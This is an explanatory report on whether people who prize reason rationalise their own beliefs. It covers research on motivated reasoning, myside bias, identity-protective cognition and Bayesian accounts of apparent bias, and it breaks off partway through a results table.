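# Rationality as a Method and as an Identity: Do People Who Prize Reason Rationalise Their Own Assumptions?

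## What it means to treat rationality as a method or as an identity

When psychologists apply the word "rationality" to beliefs, they mean forming beliefs on the basis of logic and evidence so that they fit the world. Some people treat rationality as a method, a set of habits and procedures for finding errors in beliefs, starting with their own. Some treat it as an identity, so that being rational, or belonging to a group that prizes rationality, is part of how they see themselves. A person can do both. Psychologists, philosophers and members of these groups disagree about whether prizing reason makes people less likely to defend what they already believe, makes them more likely to, or makes no difference.

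A member of a sceptics' society might sincerely say that she goes where the evidence leads. One evening she reads a study in which hospital patients recovered faster when strangers prayed for them. She checks the methods and finds that the study had sixty patients, who scored their own recovery, and that a quarter of them were missing by the end, so she dismisses it. The next morning a friend sends her a study reporting that a school programme she has campaigned for makes children happier. It has the same sample size, self-scored outcomes and share of missing participants, but she reads only the summary, is pleased, and forwards it.

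The woman is invented, but Skeptic's *The Selective Rationality Trap* describes the same pattern first-hand, from a former member of the New Atheist movement. The author recalls that fellow members criticised any study that found a benefit from prayer for its small sample, vague outcomes or uncorrected comparisons. Many of them then accepted politically welcome research with self-reported outcomes, short follow-up and heavy dropout. This is one person's recollection, with no count of how many people behaved this way, and the examples come from some of the most disputed subjects in politics. The author also cites an economist's finding of no racial difference in police shootings without questioning its method, and so may be applying scrutiny selectively too.

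In this report, a rationalist is a person who describes themself as devoted to reasoning well. Historians of philosophy instead use the word for thinkers such as Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz, who, according to *What Is Rationalism?*, trusted "pure reason" over experience as a guide to truth.

The people who most often call themselves rationalists today, or are called that by others, belong to a few overlapping groups. The rationalist community grew up around the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong from the late 2000s. Organised sceptics, such as the circle around Skeptic magazine, examine claims about the paranormal and fringe medicine. The New Atheists campaign for a scientific world-view and against claims that rest on faith. Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka (2016) observe in *Moralized Rationality* that critics often call the New Atheists strident and intolerant. Sceptics and atheists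 mostly go by those names, and even on LessWrong people argue over whether to use the word "rationalist".

### Four things that go by one name

Calling someone a rationalist may mean that she reasons well, that she values reasoning well, that she thinks she reasons well, or that she belongs to a group whose members value good reasoning. Researchers measure each of these differently.

Reasoning skill is the easiest to test, because the questions have right answers. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind for the ball is ten cents, but it costs five. Numeracy tests check whether a person can handle proportions and probabilities. Ståhl and van Prooijen (2017), in *Epistemic Rationality*, gave American online workers seven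 reflection puzzles, and in their second study added three numeracy questions and a ten-word vocabulary test. Reflection scores correlated at .58 with the other two tests combined (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). With that much overlap, it is hard to tell how much the puzzles measure a habit of checking one's first answer and how much they measure ability.

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure how much people value rationality. Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka built two. The Importance of Rationality Scale asks people to rate six statements from 1 to 7, among them "It is important to me personally to critically examine my long-held beliefs." The nine statements of the Moralized Rationality Scale concern what everyone ought to do, such as "It is immoral to hold irrational beliefs." Across eight studies, the average answer was about 5.7 on importance and 3.7 on morality, so the typical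 respondent claimed to value rationality but stopped short of calling it a duty. The two scores correlated only between .23 and .42. A third questionnaire, which Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) used in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, has eight items on whether people ought to revise their beliefs when the evidence changes. Agreeing with these items comes closest to endorsing rationality as a method, though a person can do so and still abandon the method when a favourite belief is at stake.

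Researchers usually measure a person's belief in their own rationality by asking about bias. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) had 653 Canadians and Americans read short descriptions of common biases and rate from 1 to 7 how far they showed each one and how far the average respondent did. Participants gave themselves 4.20 and the average respondent 4.73. This gap is the bias blind spot, in which people see bias in others more readily than in themselves.

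Mandel and colleagues doubt that the gap is all self-flattery. Participants read descriptions saying that people in general show the bias, so a cooperative participant will rate the average person high, but the descriptions give them no information about themselves. The ratings fit this explanation, since about 74% of participants placed the average respondent above the middle of the scale, only half placed themselves there, and self-ratings were more spread out. The measure is usable, but it may partly reflect the wording of the descriptions.

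There is no test for belonging to a group, but a researcher can ask people whether they identify with it or recruit where its members gather. Neither method measures how well those people reason.

People's scores on these measures agree less than one might expect. Ståhl and van Prooijen found that reflection scores correlated with the importance people attach to rationality at .19 in one sample and .28 in another, so the two measures share between 4 and 8 per cent of their variation. Reflection scores had almost no correlation with moralising rationality (−.08 and −.01). Ståhl and colleagues also found that people who called rationality important, but not those who moralised it, scored somewhat higher (r = .24) on self-deceptive enhancement, a rosy view of oneself measured by agreement with statements like "I never regret my decisions." This is a modest result from 184 participants, but it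 is a reason to be careful with anyone's report that they care about reason.

Confusing the four has led to at least one well-known mistake. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that cognitively sophisticated people have, if anything, a larger bias blind spot. Jonah Lehrer mistook this finding about how people see themselves for one about how they reason, and wrote in the New Yorker that smart people are more susceptible to cognitive biases. A LessWrong post, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, objected that West's team had said nearly the opposite, since most biases weaken as ability rises. According to Mandel and colleagues, sophistication in West's data was mostly unrelated to how biased people actually were.

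The woman in the sceptics' society values rationality, believes she practises it and belongs to a group that prizes it. We can't tell from the story whether she would get the bat-and-ball problem right.

### Motivated reasoning, myside bias and rationalisation

There are several words for what she did with her two studies, and they do not mean the same thing.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. The standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where a person wants one answer in particular. Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more, for instance by warning people that they will have to justify their judgments to others. People then think longer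 and rely less on first impressions. This improves their judgments only if they have a better way of thinking available and recognise it as better. In one experiment Kunda describes, people who expected to justify themselves thought harder but gave more weight to useless information.

According to Kunda, directional goals bias how people search their memory. People look for facts and rules of inference that would support the conclusion they want, and try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If they cannot build one, they give up the conclusion. So people are not free to believe whatever they like, and a motivated reasoner may well concede a strong argument. But they do not notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe the result.

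It takes some ingenuity to show that a person's wishes are influencing their judgment. In a 1987 study, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably held the same opinions about caffeine but had nothing at stake, showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as mild.

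Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, define myside bias, the broader term, as processing information in a way that favours one's own prior beliefs, opinions and attitudes. The term describes a pattern of judgment without specifying its cause. In the classic 1979 demonstration, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Each side found more fault with the study that contradicted its view, citing sample size or missing controls, and ended up holding that view more firmly. Kunda notes that the experimenters had supplied the criticisms and that, before seeing them, all the participants had moved towards the conclusion of whichever single study they had just read. She adds that the harsher verdicts might have nothing to do with desire, since a study can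 look implausible simply because it conflicts with what the reader already thinks is true.

That second caution applies to the woman and her prayer study. On the bare facts she shows myside bias, since she judged two studies with the same defects in opposite ways, but we can't tell from those facts whether her reasoning was motivated. She may have wanted prayer to fail and the programme to work. Or she may have had a low prior for prayer (a prior is how probable a person thinks a claim is before seeing new evidence) and a higher one for the programme, and so held the more surprising result to a higher standard.

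Rationalisation means finding reasons for a belief or an act after settling on it for other reasons, and taking the new reasons for the real ones. D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, gives the example of Fred, whose paper a journal has rejected with pages of detailed criticism. Fred tells himself that the work is too original for the referees, that nobody could read all the literature they mention, and that they may be planning to steal his ideas. He answers every point, but he had decided that the paper was good before he considered any of them. D'Cruz, a philosopher, distinguishes this from biased inquiry, because a biased inquirer is still trying to find out the truth and Fred is not. D'Cruz suspects that people like Fred know their reasons are inadequate, which would make rationalisation a kind of pretence. Psychologists usually don't assume that people know this.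 Jonathan Haidt, whom D'Cruz cites, holds that people construct respectable justifications for moral choices while their real motives stay hidden from them, and that account fits a sincere person better.

If the woman had already rejected the prayer study and read its methods only to find reasons to justify that, she was rationalising. If she was still open to being convinced but looked harder for flaws than she otherwise would have, she was reasoning with a motive. The school study is different because she barely reasoned about it. Rationalisation would start when her friend asked why she trusted it and she began to think of reasons.

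### Seeing it from inside

Every objection she made to the prayer study was correct. Sixty patients is a small sample, and losing a quarter of them is serious. If she reviewed her reasoning, she would find true, relevant statements and nothing to retract. Her mistake was never searching the second study for flaws, and reviewing her objections to the first would not reveal it.

Kunda raises the possibility that a wish only decides which question a person asks. Someone who hopes a new acquaintance is kind asks "Is he kind?" rather than "Is he unkind?", and then, as people ordinarily do, looks for instances that fit the question. If so, even an honest person may feel no desire influencing their reasoning, and so have no bias to notice. D'Cruz's account also suggests that rationalisation is hard to notice, since it has to resemble honest deliberation closely enough to survive a second look.

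Knowing about the bias may not protect people much from it. Wang and Jeon asked 1,014 Americans recruited online to predict either their own or another person's judgment in sixteen everyday situations, such as rating a job candidate one already likes. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive numbers mean that prior opinion influences the judgment, participants gave other people 0.26 and themselves 0.02. The difference was small, but it was largest among those who believed most strongly that such bias is common. Wang and Jeon did not measure how biased anyone was, so the result concerns only self-image. Still, it suggests that people can learn a good deal about bias and apply most of it to others. The gap faded when participants in a later study judged themselves and someone else side by side.

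Trying to be fair also does little to reduce bias. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) re-examined people's tendency to judge research harshly when they dislike its findings. Kunda reports that telling people to be objective and unbiased had no effect, but asking them how they would have judged the study if it had found the opposite removed the bias.

We can therefore test ourselves or anyone else by asking whether the person would have judged the same evidence the same way if it had pointed to the opposite conclusion. If the sixty-patient trial had found that prayer does nothing, would the woman have complained about the missing quarter? If the school study had found unhappier children, would she have forwarded it or looked for the sample size?

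In a laboratory, researchers can run the test on groups instead of relying on anyone's imagination. In 1989, Sherman and Kunda had participants read about a study of caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine made the disease worse, and others that caffeine slowed it. Participants listed fewer strengths in the study's method when the result threatened their own habits, though they could still tell its stronger parts from its weaker ones.

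The test has limits. Failing it shows a difference in treatment but not its cause, because a person with a strong prior will also look harder at a result that surprises them. People who run the test on themselves have to answer a hypothetical question using the same judgement they are trying to check, and it is easy for them to say they would have noticed.

### Where the positions part

Few people in this debate deny that people rationalise their own assumptions. They disagree about who does it most and what helps. On a view associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, people reason partly to keep their standing in groups they value, and better reasoners are better at doing so. Opponents reply that skill mostly reduces error, or that much of what looks like bias is a sensible use of prior beliefs. They also disagree about motive. Ståhl and van Prooijen propose that valuing rationality leads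 people to use their reasoning skill to find the truth, while the former New Atheist in Skeptic saw people who were vocal about valuing it relax their standards whenever the conclusion suited them.

People also disagree about whether anyone can learn to check their own reasoning. LessWrong grew around the hope that people can train themselves to notice their own errors. Others think people are much better at finding flaws in someone else's argument than in their own. If so, even a well-trained reasoner needs critics. Rationalist groups have argued in public, made predictions and made decisions for long enough to leave a record, and each side interprets that record as supporting its own view.

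## The view that reasoning skill supplies better excuses

The woman in the sceptics' society found three good objections to the prayer study in one evening because she knew how trials go wrong. A reader who had never heard of sample size or missing participants would have had to accept the study or dismiss it without a reason. Some political scientists, legal scholars and philosophers suspect that the woman's case is typical. Knowledge and skill give people more ways to resist conclusions they dislike and more material for defending ones they like, so able reasoners may hold on to their assumptions more successfully than anyone else.

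### Well-informed students and political arguments

Much of this suspicion goes back to two experiments that Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, political scientists at Stony Brook University, reported in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). They accept Kunda's account of motivated reasoning and add that feelings about political names and ideas come to mind before the facts do, so a person likes or dislikes Hillary Clinton before remembering what office she holds. The feeling then influences which thoughts follow. Taber and Lodge think people try to be fair and often can't, rather than that they are lying to themselves.

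Taber and Lodge made six predictions. People with strong feelings about an issue will rate arguments for their own side as stronger, even when asked to be objective. They will spend more time on opposing arguments, mostly attacking them. If they can choose what to read, they will choose their own side. As a result, a balanced set of arguments will make their views more extreme. The last two predictions are that these biases will be greatest in people with strong attitudes, because they have a motive, and in people who know a lot about politics, because they have more facts to argue back with. Taber and Lodge call the extra bias of knowledgeable people the sophistication effect.

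The participants were students on introductory politics courses, 126 in one experiment and 136 in the other. They answered questions about affirmative action and gun control, then did a different task on each issue. In one task, a student saw a grid of sixteen hidden arguments, labelled with sources such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns, and opened eight. In the other, the student read four arguments on each side and rated their strength from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge told everyone to be even-handed and to expect to explain the issue to other students, which should have encouraged accuracy. They also tested political knowledge with seventeen questions, such as what proportion of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto, and compared the top and bottom thirds of scorers.

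The knowledgeable students opened arguments from like-minded groups 70 to 75% of the time. Well-informed opponents of stricter gun control read an average of six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side. When rating arguments, knowledgeable students and those with strong attitudes spent four to seven seconds longer, or a quarter to a half more time, on the ones they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students also wrote their thoughts about four of the arguments. They commented far more on opposing arguments, and nearly all of those comments were hostile. This pattern was stronger among knowledgeable students.

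After rating the arguments about affirmative action, the best-informed third of students were also on average 27% more extreme in the direction they already leaned. The least-informed third became more extreme in only one of four comparisons. Attitudes polarised among students who had rated the arguments most unevenly, but not among those who had rated them evenly. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because it connects the biased reading to the change in opinion. It also improves on the 1979 capital punishment experiment, in which Lord, Ross and Lepper asked people whether they felt their views had become more extreme. Taber and Lodge point out that many later researchers who measured attitudes before and after had failed to find this shift.

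The evidence for the sophistication effect is weaker than the paper's reputation suggests. The best-informed and least-informed thirds each contained only about twenty students per issue. On affirmative action in the first experiment, prior attitudes strongly predicted how the best-informed students rated the arguments (a coefficient of 0.67, where 0 would mean no connection), but did not reliably predict the ratings of the least informed. On gun control, both groups favoured their own side about equally (0.63 and 0.69). In the second experiment, the difference between the groups on gun control was only marginally significant. Taber and Lodge also measured knowledge instead of assigning it, so well-informed students may have differed in other ways. Their measure covered political facts, such as how Congress overrides a veto, and knowing these is different from reasoning well.

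### When a belief becomes a badge

Dan Kahan theorises that people who reason well might use their skill this way to keep their standing in a group they value. He calls this kind of motivated reasoning identity-protective cognition. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) contrast it with a more familiar explanation, which they call the science comprehension thesis. According to that thesis, people disagree about climate change or nuclear waste because they understand too little science and rely too much on quick intuition. If so, better reasoners should agree more.

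Kahan's theory starts from the observation that most facts never divide people along group lines. Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and people at every level of reasoning skill mostly accept the best evidence on such questions. Occasionally, though, a factual claim comes to signal which side a person is on. For example, neighbours can infer something about a person's loyalties from her opinion on whether humans are warming the planet.

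Once this has happened, the consequences of being wrong change. If she is mistaken about the climate, she is no worse off, because her vote and her shopping are too small to alter the climate or the policy. But if she disagrees with her friends, colleagues and fellow churchgoers about it, she may lose their trust, and perhaps work as well. She therefore benefits from reading the evidence in whatever way keeps her in agreement with them.

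Adopting the views of one's friends takes little skill, only a sense of what they think. A skilled reasoner has the same incentive to adopt them but can defend them better, because she can find the flaw in an unwelcome study or a supportive result in a complicated table. Kahan and colleagues conclude that arguing this way makes sense for the individual and is not a failure to reason. If everybody does it, though, a democracy will struggle to agree on facts that affect everyone.

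This part of the theory is an argument about incentives. Kahan thinks people are drawn to their group's position without working out how dissent would harm them. Someone could accept that these incentives exist and still doubt that they change how people read a table of numbers. The experiment was meant to settle whether they do.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

In the spring of 2013 the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults for the study. They took a nine-question numeracy test, on which the average score was 3.7, and reported their party and ideology. Each person then received one problem with made-up data. In one version, researchers had tried out a new skin cream on people with a rash. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, reused the same numbers and worked through the percentages:

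| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants saw the four counts without the percentages and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. The two groups differ in size, so the answer depends on proportions. People did better without the cream, since 83.6% of the 128 who didn't use it improved, compared with 74.8% of the 298 who did. Most people take one of two shortcuts that make the cream seem to work. They notice that 223 cream users improved and only 75 got worse, or that 223 people improved with the cream and only 107 without it.

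For other participants, Kahan and colleagues swapped the two column headings and left the numbers where they were. Now 223 cream users had got worse and 75 had got better, so 25.2% of users improved, compared with 16.4% of the others, and the correct answer was that the cream helps. The shortcuts now suggested that it harms, because the large number 223 sat under "got worse". In both versions, people who compare the proportions get the right answer, while the shortcuts lead to the wrong one.

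The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a table about cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns for cities where crime had risen or fallen. If the 223 is under "increase in crime", the shortcut suggests that the ban raised crime, but the correct reading is that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall. A liberal Democrat who takes the shortcut dislikes the answer and so has a reason to look again, while a conservative Republican likes it and has no reason to go on. When the headings are swapped, the Republican has a reason to look again and the Democrat doesn't.

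The science comprehension thesis implies that highly numerate people will check the proportions in every version, so highly numerate Democrats and Republicans should agree with each other more than less numerate ones do. Kahan and colleagues predicted that highly numerate people would check mainly when the quick answer was unwelcome, and so would disagree more.

Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. In the working-paper version of the study, Kahan and colleagues report that more numerate people did better on the skin-cream problem whatever their politics. About three-quarters of the top tenth in numeracy answered it correctly, although fewer than half of the top half did. On the gun-ban problem, only 57% of the top tenth were right. To measure the division between the parties, they used a statistical model to compare two people with the same numeracy score looking at the same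 gun data, one whose politics the correct answer suited and one whose politics it didn't. At a score of three, the person it suited was 25 percentage points more likely to get it right. At a score of seven, the gap was 45 points.

The gap between the two sides widened because numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer was welcome. In that case, highly numerate liberals were 32 points more likely to find it than less numerate liberals, and the advantage for conservatives was 21 points. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the advantages were 11 and 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Highly numerate people were much better than others at reading data they liked and no worse at reading data they disliked.

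The same pattern rules out the simpler explanation that partisans ignored the table and ticked their party's answer. If they had, the least numerate would have done as well as the most numerate whenever that answer was correct. They did worse, so the people who got it right must have done the arithmetic.

The difference between the two gaps is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 either way, so the true figure could be small. Only about a tenth of the sample scored seven or more, which is roughly 110 people across four versions of the problem. Kahan and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to be right when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when they showed that it reduced crime. They suggest that many people in both parties already expected a ban to fail. If so, expectations affected people's answers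 even when they had no party to defend, and critics could still be right that prior beliefs explain the gap between the parties too.

The participants were members of the public with ordinary party loyalties, and Kahan and colleagues did not ask whether any of them prized reason. To apply the theory to rationalists, we have to suppose that some factual claims have become badges of membership among them too. For example, if the woman told her sceptics' society that the prayer study had convinced her, she might find the next meeting awkward, while being wrong about prayer would do her no harm. But this is a guess about her society, and the gun-ban data can't confirm it.

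Kahan and colleagues allow that some people may have a disposition that protects them from this kind of reasoning. They think it is rare, and separate from numeracy, scientific literacy and the habit of overriding a first answer. Many rationalists would say they are trying to develop exactly this disposition. The experiment doesn't show that they are wrong, but it suggests that being good at puzzles won't give it to them.

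### Knowing the names of the biases

Some rationalists had already expressed the same worry about themselves. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for Overcoming Bias and later founded LessWrong, recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He quickly added that she should apply this to everyone, including herself. She replied that it was great and that she was going to use it all the time.

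Yudkowsky takes Taber and Lodge's six predictions as confirmed and draws the practical lesson from the sophistication effect that people can use a list of biases to attack views they disagree with. He describes a man who had learned that experts are overconfident and used this to dismiss their forecasts. The man then offered an elaborate and shaky forecast of his own, apparently without thinking of the research on overconfidence.

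Learning a true fact about bias can make a person's judgement worse. Suppose ten equally good experts are split evenly on a question, and someone discovers that experts in general are too sure of themselves. If she trusts all ten a little less, the two sides still balance. If she remembers the finding only when she hears from the five who disagree with her, the balance shifts towards what she already thought, and learning about overconfidence has made her more overconfident. Yudkowsky says that more information never leaves an ideal reasoner worse off on average, but that people are not ideal reasoners and can be harmed by what they know.

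Accusations of bias are especially easy to misuse because everyone has biases, so one can make the charge against a sound argument as easily as a bad one. That makes it useless for telling them apart. Yudkowsky calls such an objection a "Fully General Counterargument". He once warned an acquaintance that clever people use their cleverness to defend their mistakes. The next time he said something the man disliked, the man accused him of doing that, without pointing to any flaw in what he had said.

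Yudkowsky resolved never to mention overconfidence to an audience before he had explained motivated scepticism and the way intelligent people argue themselves into error. In one lecture he spent half an hour on this theme, because he thought his listeners might go on to read about biases and never come across the warning again. The precaution is sensible, but the essay contains no evidence that it works. The story of the acquaintance gives reason to doubt it, since he had heard the warning and used it against Yudkowsky the next time Yudkowsky said something he didn't like.

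These anecdotes are about people who annoyed Yudkowsky, and he tells them from his own side, so the acquaintance may have had a point. Still, the anecdotes fit Wang and Jeon's survey, in which the people who believed most firmly in bias made the largest exception for themselves.

### Philosophers and the library book

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Ellis doubt that practice in argument protects people from rationalising, even professional philosophers, who argue for a living and learn to look for holes in their own case. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (2016) they give the example of Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She decides that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that he sold her a wet paper last week, and that everyone keeps the money in these cases. If she had seen a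 stranger pocket the $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests for cases like this. The first is whether Dana would have kept her conclusion and looked for other reasons if hers had not been available. The second is whether her reasons would have satisfied her if she had not wanted the money. They treat the answers as clues rather than proof, because even a determined rationaliser may give up when she can find nothing plausible to say, and another may happen to find a good argument.

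A trained philosopher is less likely than other people to run out of plausible things to say. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a professional ethicist who wants to steal a library book and can find a passable justification in half a dozen ethical theories. Training may help her to spot weak arguments, but it also helps her to find arguments for what she wants, and they see no reason to assume that the first effect is larger.

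Philosophy also gives a skilled reasoner many opportunities to go wrong. As Ellis (2018) writes in a blog post with Schwitzgebel, "Rationalization, like crime, requires a motive and an opportunity." People care a great deal about whether they owe money to the distant poor or whether they have a soul. They can rarely check the answers to such questions, and a long argument about them depends on many small judgments about which objection is serious, which intuition to trust and which authority to read. A slight bias in each judgment can lead a careful person to a conclusion far from the one an unbiased person would reach, even if she makes no obvious mistake.

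The evidence for this view is weaker than the argument for it. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared what ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields said about moral questions with how they behaved. If ethicists were especially good at adjusting their principles to suit their conduct, their words should have matched their behaviour unusually well, but the match was low to moderate in all three groups. In two other studies, Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to philosophers and non-philosophers. The order and wording of the dilemmas shifted philosophers' judgments as much as non-philosophers', and philosophers were at least as likely to endorse, afterwards, a general principle that made their shifted judgments look reasonable.

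Philosophers seem to rationalise about as much as other people, as Schwitzgebel and Ellis say. For the stronger claim, that expertise may make rationalising worse, they rely on studies by Taber and Lodge and by Kahan. Yudkowsky also relies on Taber and Lodge, so he agrees with Schwitzgebel and Ellis partly because all three draw on the same experiments.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis don't think all philosophical reasoning is rationalisation. Some people have accepted Peter Singer's argument that the well-off should give most of their wealth to charity, and few of them can have wanted it to be true. Others begin with a prejudice, later find good grounds for it, and then hold the belief on those grounds. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also point out that people who quickly conclude that an opponent is rationalising may themselves be rationalising, since that conclusion saves them the trouble of answering.

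### What we should expect to see

If this view is right, reasoning skill should help everybody on questions that carry no group loyalty, such as whether a skin cream works. On questions that signal group loyalty, skilled people on opposite sides should disagree about the same evidence more than unskilled people do. The extra disagreement should come from skilled people working harder when they dislike the obvious reading. The view does not imply that skilled people will make more mistakes overall, or that a person who merely values reason will be more biased.

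The view that reasoning skill supplies better excuses would be wrong if the gap between the sides stayed the same or narrowed as skill rose. A constant gap would still count against the hope that skill protects people from bias, but it would not support this view. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since Kahan's experiment, and Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, describe the findings as divergent.

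## The view that much apparent rationalisation is reasonable

If a kitchen thermometer shows 60 degrees Celsius on an ordinary afternoon, a sensible person suspects the thermometer. She does so because she was already fairly sure the kitchen was cooler, not because she wants it to be. Some psychologists and philosophers think that much of what Taber, Lodge and Kahan interpreted as motivated reasoning is similar, and that people are often right to doubt evidence that conflicts with what they already believe. Kunda raised this possibility about the capital punishment experiment, and a small calculation shows how much it could explain.

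### Two readers and one study

Suppose a new study comes out on the kind of school programme the woman in the sceptics' society campaigned for. Let H be the claim that the programme makes children happier. The study is either sound, in which case it gives the right answer 90% of the time, or worthless, in which case its result is a coin flip. Two readers, Nora and Paul, both start out 70% sure that it is sound. They differ only about H, which Nora gives a 90% chance and Paul gives 10%. Neither cares whether H is true. The study reports that the programme does not work.

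Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, takes every situation that could have produced the report and multiplies its prior probability by the chance that it would produce such a report. Each situation's revised probability is its share of the total.

| Situation | Chance of a report against H | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study sound, H true | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.063 | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.007 |
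| Study sound, H false | 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.063 | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567 |
| Study worthless, H true | 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015 |
| Study worthless, H false | 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135 |
| Total | | 0.276 | 0.724 |

For Nora, the two rows with a sound study add up to 0.126, so the study is about 46% likely to be sound (0.126 / 0.276). Her two rows in which H is true add up to 0.198, so H is about 72% likely. The same calculation for Paul gives 79% for a sound study and 3% for H.

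So two people who had the same opinion of a study before they saw its result now differ by 33 points on how likely it is to be sound. An experimenter would record myside bias in both of them, and would be correct by the usual definition, which leaves the cause open. But neither has a motive or has made a mistake. Nora would even fail the test of imagining the opposite result, because she would have rated the study 79% likely to be sound if it had found that the programme works.

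Her doubt also gives her a reason to read the study more closely than Paul does. She puts the chance that it is worthless at 54% and he puts it at 21%, so searching for faults is a better use of her time than of his. The students in Taber and Lodge's study spent extra seconds on arguments they disagreed with, and some of that time may have been well spent.

### Where the defence stops

Nora should still become less confident in H, going from 90% to 72%. Her odds on H fall from 9 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, while Paul's odds against it rise from 9 to 1 to about 32 to 1. Both should divide their odds on H by the same factor, about 3.5, regardless of their disagreement about the study's quality.

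People can easily go wrong here by using the same belief twice. Suppose Nora lowers her estimate that the study is sound to 46% because it contradicts H, and then uses that 46% to work out how far the study should move her from 90% confidence in H. She gets 81%, which is too high because she has counted her confidence in H twice, first in judging the study and again in deciding how much to update on it.

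She also cannot treat the doubtful study as new support for H, for instance by saying that the programme's critics evidently depend on shoddy research, because H was her only reason for calling it shoddy. If she finds a real fault, such as a quarter of the children missing at the end, she has learned something new and may raise her confidence again, but to 90% at most, because a study she knows to be worthless is no evidence either way.

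Further unwelcome studies should lower Nora's confidence in H, to about 42% after a second independent study of the same kind and about 17% after a third. If she instead reads one study for H and one against, her confidence should end where it began, though she will think one study is worse than the other. This simple model therefore does not justify the participants in the 1979 experiment who said that mixed evidence had strengthened their views, or the well-informed students who became more extreme after reading balanced arguments.

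Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, use Kunda's caffeine experiment to point out that people can judge a study harshly without ignoring it. The women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research harshly, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk of the disease substantially. An experimenter who had looked only at the ratings would have concluded that these women were ignoring the findings.

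Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs before and after evidence and compared them with what Bayes' rule requires. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans rated the truth of sixteen political statements, eight favourable to each party. After each rating they saw the word "true" or "false", knowing that this signal was right two times in three. Someone 80% sure of a statement who sees "false" should drop to 67%. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test came closer to the correct figures, and there was little sign that they erred more in their own party's favour. However, a single word with a stated reliability gives a clever person no details to dispute, unlike a trial report or a newspaper column.

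### Loyalty or prior belief?

In the standard experiments on politically motivated reasoning, it is hard to separate the effect of party loyalty from the effect of prior beliefs. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think that gun control works, partly because they read different newspapers. When a researcher switches a result about gun control from "crime fell" to "crime rose", the result no longer suits Democrats politically, and it also no longer fits what they already believed about guns. A difference in how people respond could come from either change. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) sets out this problem in general terms, and *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2021) tries to get round it.

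They started from an experiment Kahan published in 2013. Participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Kahan described to them as a test of open-minded and reflective thinking. Some then read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others read that climate sceptics do. Left-leaning participants thought the test more valid if they had read the first claim, and right-leaning participants if they had read the second. The gap was widest among those who had scored best.

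Tappin's (2018) doctoral thesis, *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation*, describes an earlier, five-study version of this work in detail. For two of the studies, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand invented a three-question "Open-Mindedness Test", which participants judged without taking it. Half judged it on the understanding that climate believers score higher, and half on the understanding that sceptics do. The new element was a question about whether participants themselves considered believers or sceptics more open-minded, hidden among similar questions about other groups. The answer is the relevant prior, because someone who thinks climate sceptics are closed-minded has good reason to doubt a test on which they score well, whatever her own politics.

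The figures below show how much more strongly party, or the prior, influenced the ratings as reflection scores rose. Zero means that influence did not change. Party and the prior are on different scales, so each figure is best compared with the later figure for the same factor.

| | 1,200 online workers | 2,052 people, closer to the US population |
|---|---|---|
| Party, considered alone | 0.02 (not reliable) | 0.10 (reliable) |
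| Prior, considered alone | 0.19 (reliable) | 0.23 (reliable) |
| Party, allowing for the prior | −0.03 (not reliable) | 0.06 (not reliable) |
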